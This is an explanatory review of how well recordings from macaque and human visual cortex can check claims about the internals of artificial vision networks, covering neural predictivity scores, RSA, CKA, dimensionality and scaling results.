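# What recordings from primate visual cortex can and cannot confirm about the internals of vision models

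## The visual cortex, vision networks, and the claims that need checking

Artificial vision networks are programs that turn an image into an output, such as the label "cat", by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training on large collections of images sets the numbers in that arithmetic. Humans and monkeys recognize objects with a chain of brain areas that neuroscientists call the ventral stream. Since about 2013, researchers have compared the two directly by showing the same images to a network and to a monkey, or to a person in a brain scanner, and measuring how well the network's internal activity predicts the brain's.

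Vision networks predict neural responses better than every earlier kind of model. *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition* (Kar and DiCarlo, 2024), a review that concentrates on monkeys, reports that the best networks account for 50 to 60 percent of the explainable variation in two late stages of the visual stream. Explainable variation is the part of a neuron's response that recurs when an experimenter shows the same image again. Some researchers take this success as a sign that the networks work like the visual cortex, and that neuroscience can therefore help confirm what a network's parts do. Whether neuroscience can do this depends on the specific claim about the network.

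### The ventral stream, area by area

Signals from the retina travel through a relay in the thalamus to V1, the primary visual cortex at the back of the brain. From there they go to V2, V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT). Later areas also send connections back to earlier ones. A separate pathway, the dorsal stream, helps guide the eyes and hands.

Most of the detailed knowledge of primate visual cortex comes from rhesus macaques. Kar and DiCarlo justify the choice on the grounds that macaques recognize objects about as well as people do, that they are close relatives of humans, and that experimenters can record from and disturb their neurons in ways that are not feasible in humans.

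A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual scene in which an image can change the neuron's firing. One degree of visual angle is about the width of a little finger at arm's length. For the central ten degrees of macaque vision, Kar and DiCarlo give these typical values:

| Area | Receptive field | Average delay after image onset | What drives its neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | about 1° | about 50 ms | edges and stripes at one orientation |
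| V2 | about 2° | about 60 ms | textures |
| V4 | about 4° | about 70 ms | curved contours |
| IT | about 10° | about 90 ms | faces, bodies and other complex objects |

The last column simplifies the data. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* compares responses to natural-looking textures with responses to matching noise. The difference averaged −0.07 standard deviations in V1, 0.15 in V2 and 0.50 in V4, so it was larger in V4 than in V2, the supposed texture area. V4 neurons also respond to color, orientation, motion and depth cues, and *Mapping curvature domains in human V4 using CBV-sensitive layer-fMRI at 3T* calls the area's role "still elusive".

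Neurons in inferior temporal cortex (IT) are even harder to characterize. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) describes a macaque experiment in which a typical IT neuron responded strongly to about a tenth of 213 object images, and those images had nothing obvious in common. The paper rejects the popular picture of IT neurons as narrow detectors of particular objects. *Neural correlates of visual learning and object representation in inferior temporal lobe* (Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto, 2025) nevertheless describes them as narrowly tuned to complex conjunctions of features. Both descriptions could be right if the same conjunction appears in many different images, but neither is specific enough to predict how a given neuron will respond.

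The tuning can also change while the animal is looking. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, recorded face-selective cells in three macaques. For roughly the first 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the cells had the same tuning as for other objects. The tuning then changed within 20 milliseconds, and in one face region 62 percent of the cells reversed their preference along the two main dimensions of the image description. Shi and colleagues took those dimensions from a layer of AlexNet, an early image-classifying network, so their account of what the neurons encode already depends on a network.

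DiCarlo and colleagues thought the human counterpart of IT likely lies in and around the lateral occipital cortex, but they did not consider this well established.

### What the recordings measure and miss

Neurons send signals as brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Experimenters usually count a neuron's spikes in a window of about 100 milliseconds and average the counts over repeated showings of the same image. An electrode can pick up spikes from several cells at once, so a count may cover one neuron or several, depending on the method.

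In single-cell recording, researchers sort spikes by shape and assign them to individual neurons. These recordings are the most direct evidence of what a neuron responds to, but they are slow to collect. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* used recordings from 458 V1 neurons and 255 V4 neurons in two macaques. Each set took 32 sessions, an average of about 14 V1 neurons or 8 V4 neurons per session.

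Multi-unit recording counts all the spikes near an electrode without separating them by cell. (The "units" here are biological cells, though elsewhere the word will mean artificial neurons.) Surgeons can implant arrays of these electrodes for long periods, so researchers can show far more images at each site. Papale, Wang and colleagues, in *An extensive dataset of spiking activity*, recorded responses to more than 25,000 natural images in macaque V1, V4 and IT. According to *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data*, which reuses the data, the recordings come from 15 arrays in two animals. The monkeys saw most images only once, and saw 100 test images 30 times each. However, a site's apparent preference may blend the preferences of several cells. Surgeons can also place arrays only where they can reach. *Factorized visual representations in the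 primate visual system and deep neural networks* notes that this biases one widely used IT dataset toward the posterior and central parts of the area and away from its highest stage.

Newer silicon probes, called Neuropixels, allow spike sorting in large-scale recordings. In *Triple-N Dataset*, Li and colleagues (2025) used them to record more than 30,000 visually responsive signals from the IT of five macaques over 59 sessions. The animals saw 1,000 images, far fewer than 25,000. Spike recordings of any size also don't show directly which neurons connect to which.

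Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) works in healthy people and covers the whole brain. It tracks blood oxygen, which changes seconds after neural activity does. The signal also reflects the input arriving at a patch of cortex more than the spikes leaving it, as *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* explains. The scanner gives one value per voxel, a small block of tissue that can hold a million or so cells, according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?*. A voxel in which half the cells respond only to faces and the other half only to houses can look the same as one in which every cell responds to both, so *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category* warns against strong inferences from fMRI to the selectivity of neurons. A signal that lags by seconds also could not reveal the 20-millisecond switch in the macaque face cells.

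### Layers, units and activations

A unit is one artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear rule, for example

$$a = \max(0,\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ holds the inputs, $\mathbf{w}$ the weights and $b$ a constant. The result $a$ is the unit's activation for that image. Units at the same depth form a layer, and each layer takes its inputs from the layers before it.

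In a convolutional network, each unit takes input from a small patch of the layer below. The network applies the same weights at every position, so one set of weights produces a map of activations showing where in the image its pattern occurs. Because each layer combines neighboring patches of the last, units in deeper layers depend on larger regions of the image, much as receptive fields grow from V1 to IT. Kar and DiCarlo trace the convolutional design to physiologists' findings about the visual cortex.

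A vision transformer instead starts by dividing the image into square patches, commonly 196 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and turning each patch into a list of several hundred numbers. Each layer first uses attention to mix information between patches, with their content determining how much each contributes to the others. It then passes each patch's list separately through a small network. A "unit" in a transformer can be an entry in a patch's list or an artificial neuron inside that small network. Attention can connect distant parts of the image from the first layer on, so receptive fields do not have to grow step by step.

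In both kinds of network, a layer turns an image into a list of activations that researchers can compare with a list of spike counts. *STSBench* (2026) summarizes the literature on convolutional networks as showing that early layers predict responses in V1 and later layers predict responses in V4 and IT. Kar and DiCarlo add that the order of the layers does not strictly match the order of the brain areas.

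### Why interpretability wants an outside check

Researchers can read every weight in a vision network, record every unit and run the same image a million times, which is more access than any neuroscientist has to a brain. But training adjusts millions of weights to reduce errors on a task, and nobody decides what any unit should respond to. A researcher who concludes that a unit detects dog heads therefore has no correct description of that unit to check the conclusion against.

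Interpretability research studies what goes on inside trained networks, and its mechanistic branch tries to explain a network's behavior through its parts and their connections. These methods can mislead researchers. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter about the exchange of ideas between neuroscience and machine learning, describes interventions that lead researchers to credit part of a network with a function it does not have, and simplified summaries that fit the data used to build them but fail on new data. The visual cortex is an appealing check on claims about vision networks because it solves a similar problem, was not engineered, and has been studied cell by cell for more than sixty years.

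Alignment researchers, who want AI systems to do what people intend, also have a reason to compare vision networks with brains. Someone who wants a system to avoid injuring people would like to find something inside it that corresponds to the human concept of injury. This search, called ontology identification, should be easier if networks and brains divide up the world in similar ways. The broader natural abstractions hypothesis holds that very different learners will arrive at the same summaries of the world because of how the world is structured. Brains are among the few learners outside computing that can be used to test it. The test is weaker for the many vision networks trained on photographs that people took and labeled, because their training data already contains human categories.

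Three ideas from interpretability matter for any comparison with neurons.

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has units. A feature is a property of the image that a unit, or a direction in the space of unit activations, responds to. For example, training can give three features in a two-unit layer directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, reading along either of the other directions gives −0.5, which a threshold at zero removes. If the first two occur together, each reads at half its true strength, so the arrangement works well only if features seldom coincide. The first unit's activation also changes with all three features, so no single label fits it, which complicates pairing units with neurons. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes biological neurons in the same terms and gives the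 example of dopamine neurons that encode both the value and the salience of an event.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites a layer's activations $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction, each $f_i$ measures how strongly that direction is present, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training usually minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the $f_i$, which pushes most of them to zero for any one image. Researchers then name an entry by looking at the images that activate it. Different dictionary sizes and penalties can yield different entries, and an accurate reconstruction does not prove that the entries are the features the network uses. Ba asks of such components, "Are these really the ground-truth components/features?"

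Feature visualization makes an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. The procedure starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the unit's activation, changes the pixels to increase it, and repeats. On its own, this tends to produce static-like patterns, so researchers add constraints that favor smoother or more natural images. Part of what a viewer sees therefore comes from the constraints. The image is also an extreme case, and it reveals little about the images that activate the unit moderately, which may be most of the images that activate it.

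### Five kinds of claim about a model's internals

The claim "We understand what this layer does" can mean several things. Neuroscientists make the same kinds of claims about the cortex and support each kind with different evidence.

The most modest claim is that a layer holds certain information. Researchers test it by trying to read a property, such as an object's identity, from the layer's activations. In macaques, DiCarlo and colleagues report that a weighted sum of spike counts from a few hundred IT neurons identifies objects well despite changes in position, size and background. The retina holds the same information, since later areas cannot create it, but a weighted sum of retinal responses cannot extract it. A claim about what a layer holds therefore has to specify how the information is read.

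Claims about what a unit or feature responds to, such as curves or faces, are more specific. They rest on responses to many images, and macaque face cells show that the conclusion can depend on which images are used and when the responses are measured.

Other claims describe which changes to an image leave a model's activations nearly the same. The corresponding claims about cortex are usually weaker. Many IT neurons keep the same order of preference among objects when the objects move, even though their responses become stronger or weaker. DiCarlo and colleagues call this tolerance.

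A claim about the algorithm describes the steps the system takes from the image to the result. Two systems can reach the same final responses by different steps, one in a single forward pass and the other through repeated exchanges between early and late stages. In 2012 DiCarlo and colleagues described both possibilities for the ventral stream and wrote of the actual algorithm, "We do not know the answer".

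Finally, some claims are about what the model's behavior depends on. A layer can hold information that the output never uses, so testing these claims means removing or altering something inside the system and seeing whether behavior changes. Damage to IT can impair a monkey's ability to tell complex objects apart, although some studies found mild deficits or none. Stimulating IT neurons can shift what a monkey reports seeing.

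### The inference in five premises

An argument needs the first four premises below to get from "this network predicts neurons' responses" to "this network works the way the cortex does, so neuroscience can confirm an account of its internals." It also needs the fifth to extend that conclusion to current AI systems that handle both images and text.

1. A high prediction score shows a shared representation. If a layer's activations predict how IT neurons respond to new images, the layer and IT represent images in the same way. Kar and DiCarlo come close to this when they conclude that individual neurons and their model counterparts have "surprisingly similar" response profiles.

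2. A shared representation means shared features. The properties to which the network's units or directions respond are the properties to which neurons respond.

3. Shared features mean shared computation. The network builds those features by the same steps as the cortex and uses them in the same way to produce behavior.

4. The cortex is understood well enough to serve as an answer key. Given a feature in a network, neuroscientists can say whether the cortex has a counterpart and what that counterpart does.

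5. What holds for the tested networks holds for multimodal models. Much of the evidence comes from networks that sort images into categories, and it carries over to models that take in images together with text and answer questions about them.

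## Neural predictivity: how the score is computed and what it measures

According to Premise 1, a high prediction score indicates a shared representation. The score, called neural predictivity, measures how well a fitted map from a model's activations predicts neural responses to images not used in the fitting. Research groups differ on details, but most follow the same steps, several of which limit what a high score can show.

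### From images to a score

In a typical experiment, a monkey looks at the center of a screen while a few thousand images appear, each for a tenth of a second. The averaged spike counts, usually taken from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each image appears, fill a table $\mathbf{Y}$ with a row for each image and a column for each recording site. The experimenters then run the same images through the network and record every unit in one layer, which gives a second table, $\mathbf{X}$, with the same rows and a column for each unit.

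Nobody expects a single unit to match a given neuron. Researchers instead look for a weighted sum of units that imitates each site. A layer often has more units than the experiment has images, and ordinary regression can then find weights that reproduce the measured responses perfectly and fail on new images. Ridge regression guards against this by penalizing large weights. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, write it as

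$$\hat{\boldsymbol\beta} = \arg\min_{\boldsymbol\beta}\ \|\mathbf{X}\boldsymbol\beta - \mathbf{Y}\|^2 + \alpha\|\boldsymbol\beta\|^2$$

where $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{Y}$ contain only the training images. The first term is the squared prediction error, the second is the penalty on the weights $\boldsymbol\beta$, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty favors patterns that the layer expresses strongly, because small weights are enough to make use of them.

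With the weights fixed, the researchers predict each site's responses to the held-out images and correlate the predictions with the measurements. Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because a site's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next. To estimate this variation, they split the repeats into halves, average each half and correlate the two averages, correcting for the smaller number of repeats. The result is the site's reliability, and its square root is the noise ceiling. They take the square root because reliability compares two noisy averages, while a model's predictions contain no such noise.

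Suppose a model's predictions for one site correlate at 0.55 with the measured responses, and the site's reliability is 0.81. The ceiling is $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$, and the corrected score is $0.55/0.9 \approx 0.61$. Squaring the corrected score gives the share of explainable variance that the model accounts for, about 37 percent. Papers may report this fit as either 0.61 or 37 percent, so readers have to check which convention each paper uses before comparing scores.

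To get a single score, researchers take the median over sites, then repeat the procedure for the other layers and usually keep the best layer's result, as Linsley and colleagues (2023) did in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) fitted macaque V4 recordings to each layer of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. For many sites, the first layer they tried predicted almost as well as the best one. A claim that a certain layer "corresponds to V4" may therefore rest on a small difference between layers.

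Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the primate visual system, uses partial least squares instead of ridge regression. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure, which first compresses a layer's activations to 1,000 principal components, the directions along which they vary most across images. Partial least squares then predicts the neural response from 25 weighted combinations of these components, chosen to vary together with the response as strongly as possible. The limit of 25 constrains the fit, as the penalty does in ridge regression. Kubilius and colleagues fitted the weights on 90 percent of 2,560 images, tested them on the other 10 percent, and did this ten times with different splits.

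The choice between the two methods seems to matter little, since Canatar and colleagues found that they rank models in much the same order. Ridge regression is the default in BBScore (Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari, 2026), a newer benchmarking package from Stanford that offers 21 measures.

The choice of a linear map matters more. *Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping* (Anand, Sen and Roy, 2021) replaced the linear map with a small neural network. For ResNet-50, the average error in predicting macaque recordings fell from 0.379 to 0.265, although ResNet-50 had not changed. A score therefore depends on both the layer and the map. With enough data, a sufficiently flexible map could predict IT neurons from raw pixels, and the score would then reflect the map. Researchers keep the map linear so that the score mostly reflects the layer.

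### Comparisons without a fitted map

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) requires no fitting. For every pair of images, the researcher calculates how differently the network responds to them, for instance as one minus the correlation between the two lists of activations. This gives a table of dissimilarities with a row and a column for each image. The researcher builds a second table from the neural responses and correlates the two tables. Because each entry describes a pair of images, the researcher doesn't have to match units to neurons.

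Centered kernel alignment (CKA) works in a similar way but uses similarities. After subtracting each column's mean from $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{Y}$, the researcher computes $\mathbf{K} = \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}^\top$ and $\mathbf{L} = \mathbf{Y}\mathbf{Y}^\top$, whose entries measure how alike the responses to two images are. In its linear form,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

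which runs from 0 to 1.

Unlike regression, RSA and CKA in their usual form do not ignore some units and amplify others. If a layer contains everything IT neurons respond to, along with a great deal of strong but unrelated variation, it may score well under regression, which can give the unrelated part weights near zero. It will score poorly under RSA and CKA, which count all of the variation.

### The founding results and the ranking that followed

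In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 IT sites and 128 V4 sites in two macaques as the animals viewed 5,760 images. The images showed objects from eight categories at varying positions, sizes and angles against unrelated backgrounds. They also ran nearly 6,000 small convolutional networks on the same images. Networks that categorized the objects better also tended to predict IT responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among networks that a search had selected for categorization, even though the search used no neural data.

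They then built a larger network for object recognition alone. Its top layer explained 48.5 percent of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and the layer below explained 51.7 percent in V4. An imaginary observer with perfect knowledge of every object's category predicted IT less well than the network did and explained practically nothing in V4, so the network's predictions did not come from category knowledge alone.

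Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, tested networks, including AlexNet and a successor by Zeiler and Fergus, that other groups had trained on large sets of labeled photographs. They again recorded from 168 IT and 128 V4 sites in two macaques, this time with 1,960 images and 47 repeats of each. The networks predicted IT responses about as well as the recordings from V4, IT's main source of input, did. No network accounted for all the explainable variance.

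Two further results from that experiment bear on premise 1. First, AlexNet and its successor did well and badly at the same IT sites (their accuracies correlated at 0.96 across sites), but the successor's accuracy correlated at only 0.48 with that of V4. The networks and V4 may therefore have explained different parts of IT's responses while reaching similar totals. Second, in RSA on 49 objects, the networks differed from IT by more than noise could explain before any fitting. When Cadieu and colleagues fitted the activations to IT with a linear map and ran RSA on the predictions, both networks came within the noise limit. Some of the resemblance that regression finds therefore appears only after the layer is reweighted. Storrs and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, reached a related conclusion for humans. Their nine networks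 of varied design predicted IT well once the researchers had both trained the networks and fitted them to the brain data.

Brain-Score ranks networks using this kind of comparison. In the version that Kubilius and colleagues describe, a network's overall score is the mean of four numbers: its predictivity for 88 macaque V4 sites, its predictivity for 168 macaque IT sites, its match to the pattern of human recognition errors, and its match to when an object's category becomes readable from macaque IT. A network can therefore rise in the ranking without predicting any neuron better. The shared score let researchers compare hundreds of networks, and it also gave designers a number to aim for. Recognition accuracy and IT predictivity rose together at first, but Linsley and colleagues found that this relationship had reversed among 135 networks.

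### What a high score establishes

A high score shows that the information driving the neurons is linearly available in the layer, for images like those in the test. A weighted sum of raw pixels would fail here, as it does for the retina, so the network's earlier layers must have done most of the processing that makes it so. Overfitting can't explain a high score, because the test images are new. When Yamins and colleagues fitted their map on half of the object categories, it still captured how the IT population arranged images from the other half.

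Premise 1 claims more than this, and one reason to doubt it is that a score does not reveal which image properties produced it. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) used a macaque IT dataset from Brain-Score in which the same object appears in the same pose against different backgrounds. They fitted the usual map and tested it on 168 pairs of images. Prediction was as good as usual when the network was given the picture the monkey had seen, but the explained variance fell by more than half in all four networks tested when the object was shown to the network on a different background.

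Malhotra and Bowers conclude that much of the score has nothing to do with recognizing objects. This is a fair objection to treating the score as a measure of object recognition, but a weaker objection to treating it as a measure of shared representation, because IT neurons may themselves respond to backgrounds. If they do, an exact copy of IT would also fail the swap test. The experiment does show that researchers can't infer which property a model and IT share from the design of the image set, since these images were meant to isolate objects and did not.

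A model can also score high without encoding information that matters for behavior. Cloos and colleagues (2024) adjusted artificial data step by step to resemble recordings from five experiments on monkeys. The artificial data reached high similarity scores under linear regression and CKA without encoding variables that the animals needed for their tasks. This can happen because such scores depend mostly on the largest sources of variation in the recordings, and the variables that matter for behavior may account for only a small part of the variation.

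### Dimensionality and the shape of the activations

A layer with thousands of units may vary in only a few independent ways. Effective dimensionality estimates how many. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along the $i$-th principal component, then

$$\mathrm{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Three components with equal variance give an effective dimensionality of 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give $36/18 = 2$, and a single component with all the variance gives 1.

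Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, measured the effective dimensionality of 568 layers, mostly from ResNets, and compared it with how well each layer predicted 168 macaque IT sites. Layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted IT better. This was also true among layers with the same depth and number of units, and within untrained, supervised and self-supervised networks separately. Human fMRI data from the lateral occipital region gave a similar result. The relationship was absent in macaque V1.

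Elmoznino and Bonner attribute the higher scores of high-dimensional networks partly to chance. A layer with a single dimension can predict a neuron only if that dimension happens to match what the neuron responds to. A layer with hundreds of dimensions is much more likely to include something close to a match, and regression will find it and discard the rest. High-dimensional networks should therefore usually score better even if the brain's own representation is low-dimensional. If so, a layer's score can rise because its dimensionality has increased, even if its organization is no closer to that of IT.

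Two findings suggest that the effect isn't entirely an artifact. It also appeared under RSA, which has no weights to fit. High-dimensional layers were also better for learning new object categories from 50 examples each, so a good visual system may need high dimensionality anyway. But the effect may be narrower than it first looks. Elmoznino and Bonner discuss a preprint in which Conwell and colleagues found no correlation between dimensionality and predictivity across trained networks of very different designs. They reply that architecture changes the spread of variance for reasons unrelated to learning, so a given dimensionality means different things in a ResNet and a transformer, and that Conwell and colleagues mixed variation between features with variation across image positions. The reply is reasonable, but it limits the claim to networks of similar design, and a ranking like Brain-Score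 mostly compares networks of different designs.

Canatar and colleagues provide the mathematics for separating richness from resemblance. They break a layer's activations into patterns across the set of images, each with a strength $\lambda_i$. For a map fitted on $p$ images, the expected error, as a share of the total neural response, is

$$E(p) = \sum_i W_i\,E_i(p), \qquad E_i(p) = \frac{\kappa^2}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{(p\lambda_i+\kappa)^2}$$

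Here $W_i$ is the share of the neural response that follows pattern $i$, so the $W_i$ describe how well the layer aligns with the neurons. $E_i$ is the fraction of that share still unpredicted after $p$ images, and it shrinks fastest for strong patterns. The terms $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ depend on the ridge penalty, the number of images and the full set of strengths. A layer predicts well if the neurons mostly follow its strong patterns, which can happen in more than one way.

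Two layers can get the same score even when their errors are distributed differently. For one layer, 80 percent of the response might follow a pattern with $E_i = 0.1$ and the other 20 percent a pattern with $E_i = 0.9$, for a total error of $0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26$. For another, the response might divide evenly between two patterns that both have $E_i = 0.26$, which gives the same total. The first layer captures most of the neurons' response but almost entirely misses one component, while the second captures the whole response moderately well.

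Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 516 stages of 32 networks, using macaque recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT. It matched the measured errors closely (R² of 0.97 for V4 and IT, and 0.9 for V1 and V2). Networks with similar errors often distributed them differently. Trained networks predicted IT better than untrained ones because their patterns were better aligned with the neural responses. Alignment also explained why late layers predicted IT better than early layers. In V1 the strengths of the patterns mattered more, and training made little difference. Richness may explain much of the variation in scores among similar networks, but the scores also reflect that training on images brings a network's patterns closer to those in IT.

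### Whether the score is a good target

In *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object to searching for good brain models by maximizing such scores. They argue that the field never settled what makes a model good, adopted predictivity as a stand-in and then overfitted to it. They begin with a case in which the best-predicting models contradicted known properties of the neural circuit. They conclude that a search for high scores mainly finds whatever suits linear regression. They call this an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being informative once people optimize for it.

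Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, show how far the score can move when someone does optimize for it. They started with the top vision transformer on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard and looked for weight changes that barely affected its outputs. In one run they chose changes that raised an approximation of its IT score, and in another they chose changes that lowered it. They corrected any drift in the outputs after each step. Both resulting networks gave the same top label as the original on at least 94 percent of images, but their official macaque IT scores were 0.618 and 0.719. That gap of about 0.10 is wider than the spread of about 0.075 across the seven architectures they compared.

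The gap shrank to 0.039 on recording sites and images not used in the search, so much of the original gap was specific to the data used in the search. The remaining gap is still about half the spread between architectures, so a small lead on the leaderboard is poor evidence that one design is more like the cortex than another. The score also isn't determined by what a network does, since these two networks do nearly the same thing but score differently.

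Defenders of model-brain comparison have mostly responded by proposing stricter comparisons. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) addresses the worry that linear maps are too flexible to tell the right mechanism from a wrong one. It proposes using the strictest type of map that can still translate one animal's responses into another's, so that the flexibility allowed depends on how much individual brains differ. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) calls for a stricter standard of internal similarity, to catch superficial imitations. Both proposals keep the aim of comparing internals and accept that a high score under a flexible map is not enough. *System identification of neural systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) supports them on this point. It found that the scores of quite different architectures overlapped even in tests where the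 correct answer was known.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is strongest against using scores to choose the best model. It is less convincing as a claim that scores reflect only the properties of regression, because Canatar and colleagues found that training improves models' alignment with IT.

### Predictions for unfamiliar images

If a layer and a brain area share a representation, a map fitted between them on one kind of image should also work on another. Ren and Bashivan tested this with 38 networks and recordings from V4 in three macaques. One set of images showed rendered objects on natural backgrounds. The other contained synthetic patterns and shapes, generated by an optimization procedure, with no nameable objects. The researchers fitted each map on some of the object images, then tested it on the rest and on all the synthetic images.

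| | Natural images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scores across networks | 0.68–0.84 | 0.35–0.61 |
| Sites predicted well by ResNet-50 (correlation above 0.6) | 85% | 38% |
| Sites predicted poorly by ResNet-50 (correlation below 0.4) | none | 40% |

Ren and Bashivan tested whether the drop occurred because the networks lack the features V4 uses for synthetic patterns. They fitted a new map from ResNet-50 to the neurons, using the synthetic images. It predicted responses to other synthetic images better than the old map had, so at least some of the missing information was in the network. But it could barely predict responses to natural images, so neither map captured a general relationship between the units and the neurons. A map fitted to more varied images might work for both kinds. The layer that best predicted a site was also, on average, 1.3 layers later for synthetic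 images than for natural ones.

Networks that were better at recognizing sketches, artistic renderings or corrupted photographs had no consistent advantage in predicting V4 for either image set. Most networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations (tiny changes to an image that cause a network to misclassify it) predicted V4 better than an ordinary network of the same design. Among these robust networks, scores peaked at a moderate strength of training perturbation, and the most robust networks were not the best predictors.

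For each site, Ren and Bashivan also chose five fitted models whose scores were within 2 percent of one another and compared their predictions image by image. Some of these models made nearly the same predictions, while others made very different ones. Two layers can therefore have equal scores for a neuron and still predict strong responses to different images, in which case they cannot both represent images the way the neuron does.

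## Whether larger and more accurate models match the cortex better

If networks became more like the cortex as they got better at recognizing objects, engineers would produce better brain models just by improving accuracy. The most accurate network would then also be the best place to look for the brain's features.

In 2014 there was good reason to expect more accurate models to match the cortex better. Yamins and colleagues reasoned that a perfect model of IT must recognize objects well, because IT itself supports good recognition. Their experiments with small convolutional networks suggested that the converse also held. The best networks selected for categorization alone predicted macaque IT as well as networks selected for predicting IT. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, found a similar trend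 with RSA. The more a model's representation resembled IT, the better it separated animate from inanimate objects, with a correlation of 0.75 for human IT and 0.68 for macaque IT. But they pointed out that this could be because IT responses cluster by category, so any model with the same clusters will both resemble IT and categorize well.

### Six hundred networks trained from scratch

Many comparisons of brains and networks use networks from public collections, which differ in design, training images and training method all at once. For *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained more than 600 networks themselves. They used several convolutional designs, vision transformers, and CORnet-S, a recurrent network modeled on the ventral stream. The training images came mainly from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs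 in 1,000 categories, or EcoSet, which has 565 categories chosen to reflect what people encounter. Some networks were trained on a single image per category and others on the whole collection.

Gokce and Schrimpf scored each network on Brain-Score's macaque benchmarks for V1, V2, V4 and IT, and on a behavioral benchmark that compares which objects networks and primates confuse. They then fitted a curve to each kind of score:

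$$S_{\text{behavior}} = 1 - 1.4\,\tilde{C}^{-0.06}, \qquad S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,\tilde{C}^{-0.16}$$

Here $\tilde{C}$ is the amount of computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ arithmetic operations. Putting numbers into the formulas gives:

| Training operations | Behavior | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{17}$ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| $10^{19}$ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| $10^{21}$ | 0.54 | 0.45 |

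The neural curve levels off at 0.48. The behavioral curve approaches 1, but so slowly that a score of 0.9 would take about $10^{32}$ operations. The formula therefore reaches perfect agreement with behavior only in the limit, and Gokce and Schrimpf caution that their curves may not hold outside the range they tested. Within that range, behavioral scores were still improving when neural scores had nearly stopped.

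Extra training images improved the match to the cortex more than extra parameters did. By one estimate, the best use of additional compute is to increase the number of images as the 0.7 power of compute and the number of parameters as the 0.3 power. Ten times the compute would then mean about five times the images and twice the parameters.

Scale improved the models' match to behavior most, followed by their match to IT, V4, V2 and V1. This fits Canatar and colleagues' finding that training barely improves predictions of macaque V1. Fully convolutional networks scored fairly well before any training, while transformers started lower and needed more images to catch up. CORnet-S did well when trained on few images but lost its lead as the number of images grew.

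Changing the training method did not remove the plateau. Networks that learned without labels also leveled off, and adversarial training moved networks further along the same curve. The choice of training images mattered more. Networks trained on photographs of places fell below the curve, and training on handwritten digits barely raised the score.

The plateau could still be an artifact of the benchmarks. The V1 and V2 scores are based on 315 texture images and about a hundred neurons per area, and the V4 and IT scores come from a single set of rendered objects.

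### More recordings, and more images for fitting

In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) repeated the analysis on eight datasets. Three contain macaque electrode recordings. The other five come from humans: two from fMRI, two from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical signals at the scalp, and one from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head. Scores leveled off with training scale in all eight. Networks from a public collection followed the same curves, even though the researchers had not used them to fit the curves.

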